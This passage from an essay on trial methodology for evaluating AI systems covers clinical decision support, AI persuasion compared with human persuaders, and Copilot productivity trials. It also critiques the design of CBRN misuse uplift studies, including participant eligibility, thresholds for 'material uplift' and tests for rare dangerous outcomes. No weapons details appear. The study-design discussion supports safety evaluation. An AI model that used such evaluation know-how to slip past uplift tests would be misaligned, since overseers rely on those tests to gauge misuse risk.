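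Clinicians with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. The physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better medicine. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%, and judgments of history-taking depend heavily on what the clinician writes down.

Penda's usual care was also atypical. An earlier set of automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised adherence to clinical guidelines from the national level of 40% to over 90%. From February 2024 Penda had offered a previous version of AI Consult, which clinicians used in about 60% of visits. A clinic with paper records would have a different baseline, and its staff might gain more from the tool or might find it impossible to use.

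*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared care plans from before and after health workers received feedback from a language model at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after the feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and judged the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which. This design keeps the patient and the health worker constant, and the physicians had more information than notes alone would provide. But a second look might improve a plan without any AI, and workers who know that feedback is coming may take less care over the first draft. Asking workers to check their plans again without AI feedback would be a suitable active control.

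### What happened to the patients

Better notes did not measurably improve how Penda's patients felt. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and only about 40% of patients answered.

A later trial looked more closely at patients, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI assistance. The medical education site ReachMD gives the treatment failure rates as 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in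 real-world primary care trial* says the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, patients never saw the tool, so it gave them little reason to feel more hopeful. The clinicians knew whether they had AI, which may have encouraged them to write more careful notes. This could help explain why the notes improved and the patients did not. Other explanations are possible, since treatment seldom failed in either group and better decisions may take longer than two weeks to affect someone's health. The trial also began four days after the first study ended. Unless Penda kept the same clinicians in the control group, some of the control clinicians had recently spent weeks learning from AI Consult.

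Patients' reports can be misleading even when patients know nothing about the AI. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. If so, a tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could improve care but leave patients less satisfied.

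### Active controls and human experts

Research on persuasion shows how much the measured effect of a single AI condition can depend on the comparison group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated how strongly they agreed with a policy position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Some talked to an AI system that tried to persuade them, and others talked to a human who did the same. An active control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

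| Comparison | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat with an AI system | about 13 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The neutral chat controls for any effect of talking to a chatbot or answering the same questions twice. It doesn't control for spending 14 minutes thinking about the policy, which might change some people's opinions whoever they were talking to. The comparisons with human persuaders do control for this, since those persuaders discussed the same policies.

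Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system. This is better blinding than is usually possible in a therapy trial, but many participants could probably guess, because the AI replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second study, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to a debater's speed and message length. These systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI, and no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

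Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. When they slowed it down, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human-like, so slowing it down changed more than the amount of information, though their ratings of its arguments changed most. Slowing the AI down makes sense for a researcher comparing the quality of arguments, but not for a campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers, because speed is part of what the campaign would be buying.

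The human persuaders were also restricted. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Real campaigners can paste in prepared answers. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but here they had to persuade strangers by typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might be more or less persuasive by voice or face to face.

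In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 6.6 pence, so the researchers stated that the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than it sounds, because the confidence interval for the canvassers ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the upper end, the AI would be less than twice as effective. The direct comparison between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable. The AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

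Participants who guess what researchers want may also say they changed their minds when they didn't. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the political conversations five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect. They argue that people who were only trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to show any effect after so long. That is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but we can't tell from it how much of the other 11 was real persuasion that faded.

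### Practising with AI and working without it

Extra time causes a similar problem in schools. Suppose a school gives one class an extra hour a week with an AI tutor and keeps another on its usual timetable. If the first class does better in the exam, the extra hour alone may explain the difference. To equalize study time, the school could give the second class an hour of supervised textbook practice, or use the tutor in place of an existing homework hour. The second option is closer to the decision a school with a full timetable would face.

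If the study is meant to measure learning, both classes should also sit the exam without AI. Pupils who can use the tutor during the exam could score well without having learned much.

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' second study similarly spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had changed people's minds, and see what the AI would have said in their place. When they went back to persuading people on their own, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

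The study compared the debaters with their own earlier performance, so even a large improvement would have been hard to credit to the AI. By then the debaters had also had more practice, and feedback on their past conversations that a human coach could have given. A control group of debaters who received eight hours of ordinary coaching would have separated the AI's effect from the effects of practice and feedback.

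Korom and colleagues report a more encouraging sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. But clinicians in the AI group were still using the tool and receiving coaching, so the figures don't show how they would perform if Penda took both away.

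### Choosing between usual care and an active control

Researchers who prefer active controls want to know whether the AI itself is responsible for a benefit. If a printed workbook with daily reminders helped people as much as Therabot did, a clinic could use the workbook, and its staff would not have to correct a chatbot. A trial cannot rule out that the workbook would help as much if it compares the chatbot with a waiting list, or if it gives everyone a chatbot and varies only its style.

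The case for usual care is that clinics and schools choose between adopting the system and carrying on as before, not between a therapy chatbot and a dummy one. Patients who use the chatbot after the trial will also know they are using it, and any comfort they take from that is real. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that whether persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed depends on how it compares with what it displaces.

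Active controls can also mislead. A friendly chat about gardening may itself relieve loneliness, in which case the trial will understate how much a therapy chatbot helps. If the control activity is too dull, participants may realise they are in the control group and stop expecting to benefit, so the two groups' expectations will again differ. Researchers can check for this difference by asking both groups early in the study how much they expect to benefit.

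Usual care is the better comparison for deciding whether to adopt an AI system, as long as it resembles what the adopter's own patients or pupils get now. If people would otherwise get no help, a waiting list is a rough substitute, though it may exaggerate the benefit. A human professional is the right comparison when an organisation is thinking of replacing one. A chatbot that does slightly worse than a therapist may still be worth offering to people who have no therapist. A study needs an active control to support the claim that the AI's advice causes the benefit.

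A trial with three groups could answer both the adoption question and the question about the AI, but it would be expensive. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect being measured. In the invented example, the chatbot beat the waiting list by 7 points and the dummy by 2. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 12 times as many people in each group, since (7/2)² is about 12.

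## Which people should be compared: novices, experts or unusual users?

Whether an AI system helps someone succeed at a task depends on how skilled they already are. In an invented example, people need 60 points to complete a task, and an AI system adds 20 points to everyone's score. A novice who would score 20 alone rises to 40 and still fails. A student rises from 45 to 65 and succeeds. An expert who would score 70 alone succeeds either way. A trial of students would show a higher success rate with the system, while a trial of novices or of experts would show no change.

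AI systems don't help everyone equally. Users have to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer, carry out a good one and care enough to keep trying. A trial's result therefore depends on its participants' prior skill, practice with AI and motivation.

### How well novices use a model

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices on computer-based tasks, comparing the internet alone with access to several LLMs. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and each worked in one condition. After statistical adjustment, LLM access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The researchers describe the improvement as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

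Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using models and about 33% for experts who had the internet but no LLMs. Novices with models did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, by 28% to 21%. That result is weaker evidence because a few participants had found questions from the exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

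Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices did not get the best available help from the models, and found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A practised user might have gained more from the same models. The study can't show how much the experts would have gained, because they never had LLMs.

People's skill at using AI, often called AI literacy, may improve after a model is released, so a trial of today's beginners may make the model look safer than it will prove to be. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider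 those later years.

AI literacy can also bias the comparison within a trial. Suppose a model adds 20 points for experienced AI users and 5 for everyone else, and the two kinds of people are equally common. The average effect is 12.5 points. If experienced users happen to make up 70% of the group with the model, that group gains 15.5 points on average. In a group of ten, experienced users will make up 70% or more about one time in six.

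### Students and employees in place of attackers

Researchers call the people who stand in for attackers a proxy population. The novices in the Active Site trial had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience. These participants differ from attackers in ways that can raise or lower the measured uplift.

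Motivation is the hardest difference between volunteers and real attackers to judge. A determined attacker might question a model for weeks and check its answers against other sources, in which case a trial of less committed volunteers understates the uplift. But a determined attacker without a model would also keep searching, and might eventually find what the model supplies in an afternoon. A short trial would then overstate the uplift, because the control group runs out of time while there is still useful material to read. A safer conclusion is that volunteers' success rates, with or without AI, understate what a determined attacker could do.

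Participants' education can also bias a trial in either direction. Students and laboratory employees are probably better than most untrained people at learning from technical writing. If they can do the task without a model, a trial that recruits them will understate how much the model helps less educated people. If people need some education to follow the model's instructions, the same trial will overstate that help.

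Volunteers also have no reason to hide what they ask a chatbot, whereas an attacker may avoid using one for fear that the company keeps records or calls the police. That would make the real uplift smaller than the trial's. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that, before a study starts, researchers survey experts and decision-makers about how good its proxies are. This at least prevents researchers from deciding which way the sample was biased after seeing whether they like the result.

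### Who could take part in the Amazon and Nemesys study

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually precise rules for choosing novices. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at Amazon and specialists from Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to write plans, with or without an unreleased model, for fictional attacks that nobody carried out.

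The researchers set a floor and a ceiling on participants' training in each domain:

| Domain | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience |
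| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished degree in physics or a related field, with relevant coursework |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Gupta and colleagues argue that people without a minimum background could not act on a model's instructions, and would also face so many other obstacles that the model would add very little risk. The nuclear domain has no such minimum because introductory courses teach little about weapons, and the scenario relied on skills that no standard course covers.

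Gupta and colleagues excluded untrained people, which makes sense if the question is who could carry out an attack. But their participants only had to write a plan, and untrained people can gain a lot on written tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants from non-science fields scored about 28% on difficult virology questions with LLMs and 5% without them. Gupta and colleagues assume, without testing it, that such people could not act on what they learned.

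In a study with a control group, including experts doesn't inflate the measured effect just because they can already plan attacks without a model. Experts would appear in both groups, so their existing ability would cancel out. This answers one of the two reasons given for an upper limit on participants' expertise, which is that including trained people would mix existing expertise with uplift. Suppose a model raises novices' scores from 30 to 40 and experts' scores from 80 to 84. The average effect is 10 points among novices and 7 in an equal mixture, so including the experts lowers it. They would raise it only if they gained more than novices did, or if too many of them were assigned to the group with the model.

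The better reason for testing novices is that most safety frameworks are meant to determine whether a model would let people pose a serious threat who otherwise could not. Amazon's framework refers to a "non-subject matter expert", and the study's sample fits that threshold well. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports full consensus only on measuring uplift for low-skilled people.

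But the same brief lists companies whose thresholds also cover experts. Microsoft's covered help to people with doctoral-level training, and one of OpenAI's covered an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat. Companies' thresholds for cyberattacks vary just as much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's referred to a moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level understanding, while one from Magic, an AI developer, included cutting an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold.

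There is a good case for testing skilled people too, because they may learn to exploit a model before novices can, and some past attackers were well trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. A result about people below Amazon's ceiling provides little reassurance about a group like that.

### Two kinds of uplift and a strict rule

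More than 2,000 people registered for the Amazon and Nemesys study, and the researchers checked each person's eligibility by hand. They divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

- The crossover group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with the model on the second.
- The control-only group wrote plans without the model on the first day and did not return.
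- The model-only group wrote plans with the model on the first day and did not return.

People without the model could use a traditional search engine. The researchers tried to balance prior experience with LLMs across the three groups. They classify the study as a randomised trial but do not explain how they randomised participants.

Generative uplift is the model's effect on writing a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues estimated it by comparing the model-only group with everyone who worked without the model on the first day. Revisionist uplift is the model's effect on improving an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with that group's first-day plans.

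Two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' operations scored each plan, and another expert joined when scores differed too much. The graders did not know which plans involved the model. Staff removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me" from the text, but graders may still recognise AI-assisted writing by its style. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with LLM access were about 38 words longer and more often contained step-by-step lists.

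The researchers would declare material uplift only if at least one measure showed a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. That is one point on an 11-point scale, or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability. The significance test used a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Both the generative and the revisionist comparison had to meet both conditions.

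The size requirement keeps a trivial difference from counting as a warning just because a study was large enough to detect it. But the 10% threshold is a judgement, and a gain of 9 percentage points in the chance of a successful attack would not be trivial. Requiring two comparisons to agree also reduces false alarms, but it makes missing a real danger more likely. That is an odd priority for a safety test unless a company treats a single positive comparison as a warning.

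Only the radiological domain met the rule. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but gave them no technical uplift. The researchers found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domain. Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues say the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Depending on the domain, experts also rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted work as equivalent to expert instruction or better. The highest figure was for chemistry, where the model failed the test of material uplift. These ratings covered only work done with the model, so they don't show how much of the quality came from the model.

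The text gives the number of participants as 527, but the group sizes in the paper's main table sum to 531 (137 chemical, 139 biological, 120 radiological and 135 nuclear). Gupta and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table's counts of model-assisted plans agree with its group sizes, so the error is not an obvious slip in one row. The difference is less than 1% and is unlikely to affect the findings.

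### What the second day can't show

The crossover group spent six hours writing plans on the first day and four more revising them with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could have come from the model, the extra hours, or returning to a problem after a break.

Suppose plans in the crossover group rise from 40 points to 52. If people revising with only a search engine would have reached 49, the model added 3 points and the extra time added 9, but the study would record a revisionist uplift of 12. Graders were told that participants worked under time pressure while a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare, which suggests that time did matter.

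The extra time could not have produced the radiological finding by itself, because the generative comparison also had to pass, and everyone in it worked for one six-hour day. Technical experts gave radiological plans written from scratch with the model an average 28% chance of working as intended, compared with 17% for plans revised with it. Different people wrote the two sets of plans, but the gap suggests that four more hours did not automatically produce a better plan. Participants may have stayed attached to their ideas from the first day, which would make the model look less useful for revision than it could be.

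A modest change would have separated these explanations. The control-only group could have returned for a second day and revised its plans with the search engine. The researchers could then have estimated revisionist uplift as

(average improvement with the model) − (average improvement without it)

If a control group had the same extra four hours but no model, the effect of the extra time would cancel out of the comparison. Without that group, the revisionist figures compare a second day with a model to no second day at all. Gupta and colleagues report that the generative and revisionist results pointed in opposite directions in at least one domain, and attribute this to a difference between creating and refining plans, but the extra time is another possible reason.

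### When the average barely moves

An attack may need only one capable person, so the average can be the wrong quantity to watch. In an invented example, experts score plans from 0 to 100 and regard anything above 80 as dangerous. A hundred people work without a model and a hundred similar people work with one:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 30 | 99 | 96 |
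| People who score 85 | 1 | 4 |
| Average score | 30.55 | 32.20 |
| People above the danger threshold | 1 in 100 | 4 in 100 |

The average rises by only 1.65 points, far below a requirement of 10% of the scale, but the number of dangerous plans quadruples. If the model also distracted the other 96 people and lowered each of their scores by 2 points, the average would fall to 30.28, and a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the model made attackers slightly worse.

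*Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) describes a treatment that harms most people but has a positive average effect because it helps a tiny proportion enormously. An employer who relied on an AI tool's average effect might buy one that slows down nearly all of their staff.

The significance test may miss rare cases as well. Gupta and colleagues used Wilcoxon tests, which rank the scores or the changes in them. In the invented example, a randomly chosen person with the model outscores a randomly chosen person without it about 51.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) explains that other tests are much more powerful than conventional rank tests when only a small fraction of people respond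 dramatically.

One such test, the Stephenson rank sum, gives extra weight to the highest scores. The person ranked r from the bottom receives a weight equal to the number of groups of k people in which that person would come top:

C(r − 1, k − 1)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. When k is 2, the test is equivalent to Wilcoxon's, and the top person out of 100 counts about twice as much as the 50th. When k is 6, the top person counts about 37 times as much as the 50th.

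Researchers don't know in advance which weighting suits their data, and trying several and reporting the most favourable one produces too many false positives. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, propose a test that combines several weightings and corrects for using more than one. In a trial of a teacher training programme, their test suggested that about half of the teachers had benefited, while a badly chosen single test would have suggested that only a small minority had.

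Better tests can't make up for too few people. The model-only groups in the Amazon and Nemesys study had between 35 and 49 members. If 4% of such people could write an exceptionally dangerous plan with the model, a group of 45 would include none of them about 16% of the time. Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 1% rate, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes more than 400 people per group.

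Even a very large trial cannot identify exactly whom the model made dangerous. In the example, the model may have made three people dangerous and had no effect on the one who already was, or it may have made four new people dangerous and confused the one who would have succeeded alone. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) explains that researchers generally cannot determine exactly how many people had effects above a given size, because they see only one of each person's two potential outcomes. This matters less for misuse than it might seem, because the main concern is the rise from 1% to 4%, which a randomised trial can estimate.

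### What to do about differences between people

Trimming means removing the most extreme results before analysis. It can be reasonable when a company is measuring how much time a tool saves a typical employee and one person left a timer running all weekend. In a study of misuse, it may remove the people the researchers are looking for. If they dropped the top four scores from each group in the example, both averages would be 30 and the effect would disappear. Researchers should remove a score only if they can show that it is wrong, preferably without knowing which group it came from, and should report the result with and without it.

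Stratifying by skill loses less information. Researchers sort people into levels by skill or experience with AI, then randomly assign people to groups within each level. This keeps the groups balanced, produces an estimate for each level, and lets readers reweight the average for a different population. If a model adds 2 points for beginners and 12 for experienced users, a sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 7. In a population that is 90% beginners, the average would be 3. As more people learn to use AI, readers can change the weights without running another trial.

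Dividing participants into levels requires enough people in each one. A model-only group of 45, split into three levels, leaves 15 in each, and researchers may never find enough exceptional users to form a level of their own. Kim and colleagues warn that simply adding up rank scores may let the large levels outweigh the small ones, so a striking effect among a few experts could disappear. In observational data, an exceptional user may have no comparable non-user.

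Some researchers train all participants to use AI before the study, as Active Site did. This reduces accidental differences between the groups and may make participants more like the users of a few years from now. But it makes them less like today's public, which is a problem if the study is meant to measure how a model affects people now. A few hours' instruction is also a weak substitute for months of practice. Researchers can screen out people with little AI experience for similar reasons, but they then can't measure the effect on beginners.

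Researchers should decide which subgroups they will report before they see the results. If a model has no effect on anyone and researchers test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. Committing to a short list prevents them from searching until they find an effect. In a misuse study, researchers could commit to reporting results for people with and without AI experience, as well as the share of plans above a danger threshold.

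A fixed list can miss important kinds of user because nobody can anticipate them all. If one participant with an unusual background produces a far more dangerous plan than anyone else, the researchers should describe the case and label it as unplanned. A single case is weak evidence of a general effect, but it is a good reason to recruit more people like that participant for the next study.

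## How should people who hardly use the system be counted?

If most people ignore a tool that helps its users a great deal, the average effect will be small. In September 2022, Microsoft offered GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to a random half of about 1,700 developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. But if the analysis leaves out the people who ignored the tool, randomisation no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

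### Four answers from one trial

In a hypothetical trial, researchers offer an AI system to 100 randomly chosen people and withhold it from another 100. Forty of those offered the system use it. The task success rate is 45% among users (18 of 40), 20% among non-users (12 of 60), and 30% among everyone offered the system. In the control group, it is 24%.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
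| Intention-to-treat: everyone offered the system against all controls | 30 − 24 | 6 points |
| Complier effect | 6 ÷ 0.4 | 15 points |
| Per-protocol: users against all controls | 45 − 24 | 21 points |
| Users against non-users in the same group | 45 − 20 | 25 points |

A per-protocol analysis keeps only people who followed the study's rules. If the rules require the first group to use the system, the analysis excludes 60 of its members but keeps all 100 controls.

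The complier effect is the effect on people who use the system if offered it and would not otherwise. Suppose that the offer does nothing for people who ignore it. The intention-to-treat effect is then a mixture of the effect on the 40 users and an effect of zero on everyone else:

6 = (0.4 × effect on users) + (0.6 × 0)

The effect on users must therefore be 15 points. When some controls find a way to use the system too, the general formula is

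complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the control group)

If 10 of the 100 controls had used the system, the difference in use would be 0.3, and the same 6 points would imply a complier effect of 20 points. Researchers who didn't know about those 10 people would still divide by 0.4 and report 15.

The control group shows why the last two comparisons in the table are too high. Because the researchers assigned people at random, about 60 of the controls would have ignored the offer. They should succeed at the same rate as the 60 who did ignore it, so they account for about 12 of the control group's 24 successes. The other 12 or so must come from the roughly 40 controls who would have used the system. Nobody can pick out those 40, but their success rate without the system is about 12 out of 40, or 30%.

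People inclined to use the system were therefore already better at the task, and the system raised their success rate by 15 points, from 30% to 45%. Comparing users (45%) with all controls (24%) gives a difference of 21 points, 6 of which are selection bias. The bias grows to 10 points when users are compared with non-users (20%), a difference of 25 points.

### What the formula assumes

The formula depends above all on the assumption that the offer affects results only by getting people to use the system. Suppose the offer came with a training session, and the session alone raised everyone's success rate by 3 points. Then only 3 of the 6 points in the intention-to-treat effect would come from using the system. The true effect of use would be 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 points, but the formula would still give 15. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any side effect of the offer by 2.5, and the multiplier grows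 as the share of users shrinks, so the assumption matters most when few people use the system.

Hope among people who receive an offer, or disappointment among those who don't, would also be a side effect. The formula also requires that the offer changes how many people use the system, that nobody would use it only if they weren't offered it, and that users don't affect other participants' results.

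The division makes the estimate larger but doesn't add any evidence of an effect. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 18 points for the intention-to-treat effect and from about −16 to 46 points for the complier effect, so both include zero.

### Copilot at three companies

The Microsoft trial was one of three that Cui and colleagues analysed. The other two were at the consulting firm Accenture and at an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which gave all its developers Copilot within a few weeks but randomised which teams went first. Across 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests completed each week by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. This is a complier effect, so it applies to developers who used Copilot because they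 were given access, not to developers in general.

Many developers who were offered Copilot never used it. Two reminder emails in February 2023 brought take-up in Microsoft's offered group to 42.5%. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage their staff, and take-up there levelled off at just over 60%. Cui and colleagues counted developers as users from their first use onwards, even if they later gave up. The 26% gain is therefore an average over regular users and people who tried Copilot once, and regular users may gain more.

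Cui and colleagues report both effects for Microsoft and Accenture, using only the weeks before the control groups gained access. The intention-to-treat effect was a 4.66% increase in pull requests and the complier effect was 20.16%, but chance could explain either one. At Microsoft alone, the figures were 3.91% and 22.19%, which implies a divisor of about 0.18. This divisor is the average difference in use over the 29 weeks. It is well below the final take-up rate of 44.2% among developers offered Copilot because most adopters started late. Dividing 3.91% by the final take-up rate would give about 9%, less than half the complier effect.

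The assumption that offering Copilot affects output only through its use is easier to accept at Microsoft, which sent emails, than at Accenture. An Accenture manager who urged the chosen developers to adopt Copilot may also have made them feel watched, which could itself have raised their output. Microsoft's trial was more precise and has nearly two thirds of the weight in the combined estimate, so this problem can't account for most of the 26%. But Microsoft owns Copilot, and two members of the research team worked there.

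The developers who respond to an offer may also differ from other developers. Cui and colleagues point out that they could be those with the most to gain, such as junior staff who still read every email, or they could be less active developers who write little code and gain little from help with it. The complier effect would overstate the benefit of universal adoption in the first case and understate it in the second.

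### How much use counts as use?

The formula treats use as yes or no, but real use ranges from one question to hours a day. Researchers have to choose how much use counts as a yes, and the complier effect depends on that choice.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, ran a trial with 759 MBA students. They randomly assigned each student two of ten class discussions to prepare for by talking aloud with an AI discussion partner. Among the 504 students with data from both assigned classes, take-up depended heavily on how use was defined. Depending on the class, 92.2% to 98.9% of assigned students submitted at least one conversation, but only 38.1% to 67.0% talked for ten minutes or more. The researchers call ten minutes or more "qualifying use" and estimate the effects of both assignment and qualifying use.

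Suppose an offer like this one had an intention-to-treat effect of 6 points. If 95% of students count as users, the complier effect is 6.3 points. If only the 50% who talked for at least ten minutes count, the complier effect is 12 points. The higher figure is correct only if conversations of less than ten minutes have no effect. If a five-minute conversation also helps, 12 points overstates the effect on students who talked for longer, because it includes the benefit to those who talked for less.

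Setting the threshold low avoids this error, but the result then describes people who may have barely used the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests defining compliance in practical terms, such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks, and also tracking partial use. A threshold that high is useful for describing who followed instructions, but it makes a poor divisor because someone who used the tool for 70% of their tasks would count as not having used it.

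### Minimum-use rules

A minimum-use rule excludes people who used the system too little. If researchers apply it after randomisation, they can find an effect where there is none. Suppose the system in the invented trial is useless. In each group of 100, the 40 people inclined to use it succeed 30% of the time with or without it, and the other 60 succeed 20% of the time. Both groups then have a success rate of 24%, and the intention-to-treat effect is correctly zero. If the researchers exclude the 60 people in the treatment group who didn't use the system, they will compare 30% with 24% and report a 6-point benefit.

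It is safer to apply the same exclusion rule to both groups, based on something both groups do, such as attending sessions or spending two hours on the task. But the same rule can still remove different kinds of people from each group. A chatbot might let the most able participants finish in an hour and so fail a two-hour minimum, while equally able controls would pass it because they were still searching the web. The rule would then remove the best performers from the chatbot group only. In the Active Site trial, excluding people who attended irregularly from both groups moved the cell culture result across the usual threshold for significance.

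Researchers should also set the exclusion rule in advance, as with subgroups. Whoever applies it should not know how participants performed or, where possible, which group they were in. Usage logs often show which group someone was in, but the person reading them can still be kept from seeing the scores. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers register such exclusions before the study and report how many people they removed and why.

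The safest time to apply a minimum-use rule is before randomisation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) admitted only people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had had an account for at least a month. They then randomly assigned 625 of them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The rule could not unbalance the groups because the researchers applied it before assigning anyone. It does narrow the population, so the results describe established users, not people who open a chatbot once a month.

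Someone testing a new system has no existing users to recruit, but could ask all volunteers to use a different AI tool for a week and randomise only those who kept using it. This would exclude many of the people likely to ignore the new system if offered it.

### People who leave the study

An intention-to-treat analysis needs a result for everyone, and people who leave often don't provide one. Suppose ten of the people offered the system in the invented trial leave before the final test, which they would have failed. The success rate among those who remain rises from 30% to 33.3%, and the measured effect rises from 6 points to 9.3, although nobody has done any better.

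The trial by Zhao and colleagues has this problem in its follow-up. Two weeks after the abstinence period ended, the researchers surveyed participants again and found that the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group. But the follow-up included 233 of the 306 people in the 14-day group (76%) and only 209 of the 319 in the one-day group (66%). If the controls who didn't answer were mostly content and busy, those who remained would be lonelier than the full group, and abstaining would look better than it was. But if the loneliest controls had stopped answering, abstaining would look worse than it was. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which can't correct for changes during the study. The follow-up is therefore weaker evidence than the result from the two weeks of abstinence.

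Losing many participants does less harm when the loss is unrelated to the treatment. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot trial after laying off 42% of the developers taking part. Cui and colleagues found that the layoffs affected both groups about equally and that the 204 remaining developers were similar across the groups before the trial. The missing records of who had used Copilot were a bigger obstacle. Under a cautious assumption about those records, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 39% reduction in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial with the other three would lower the combined estimate of the increase in pull requests from 26% to 21%.

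Researchers can check how much missing results could change a finding by assuming first that everyone who left failed, then that they all succeeded. If 10 of the 100 people offered the system had left with unknown results, and 30 of the remaining 90 had succeeded, the group's true success rate would be between 30% and 40%. Compared with a control group's rate of 24%, the effect would be between 6 and 16 percentage points. A conclusion that holds across that whole range doesn't depend on why people left.

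### Why heavier use is not a larger dose

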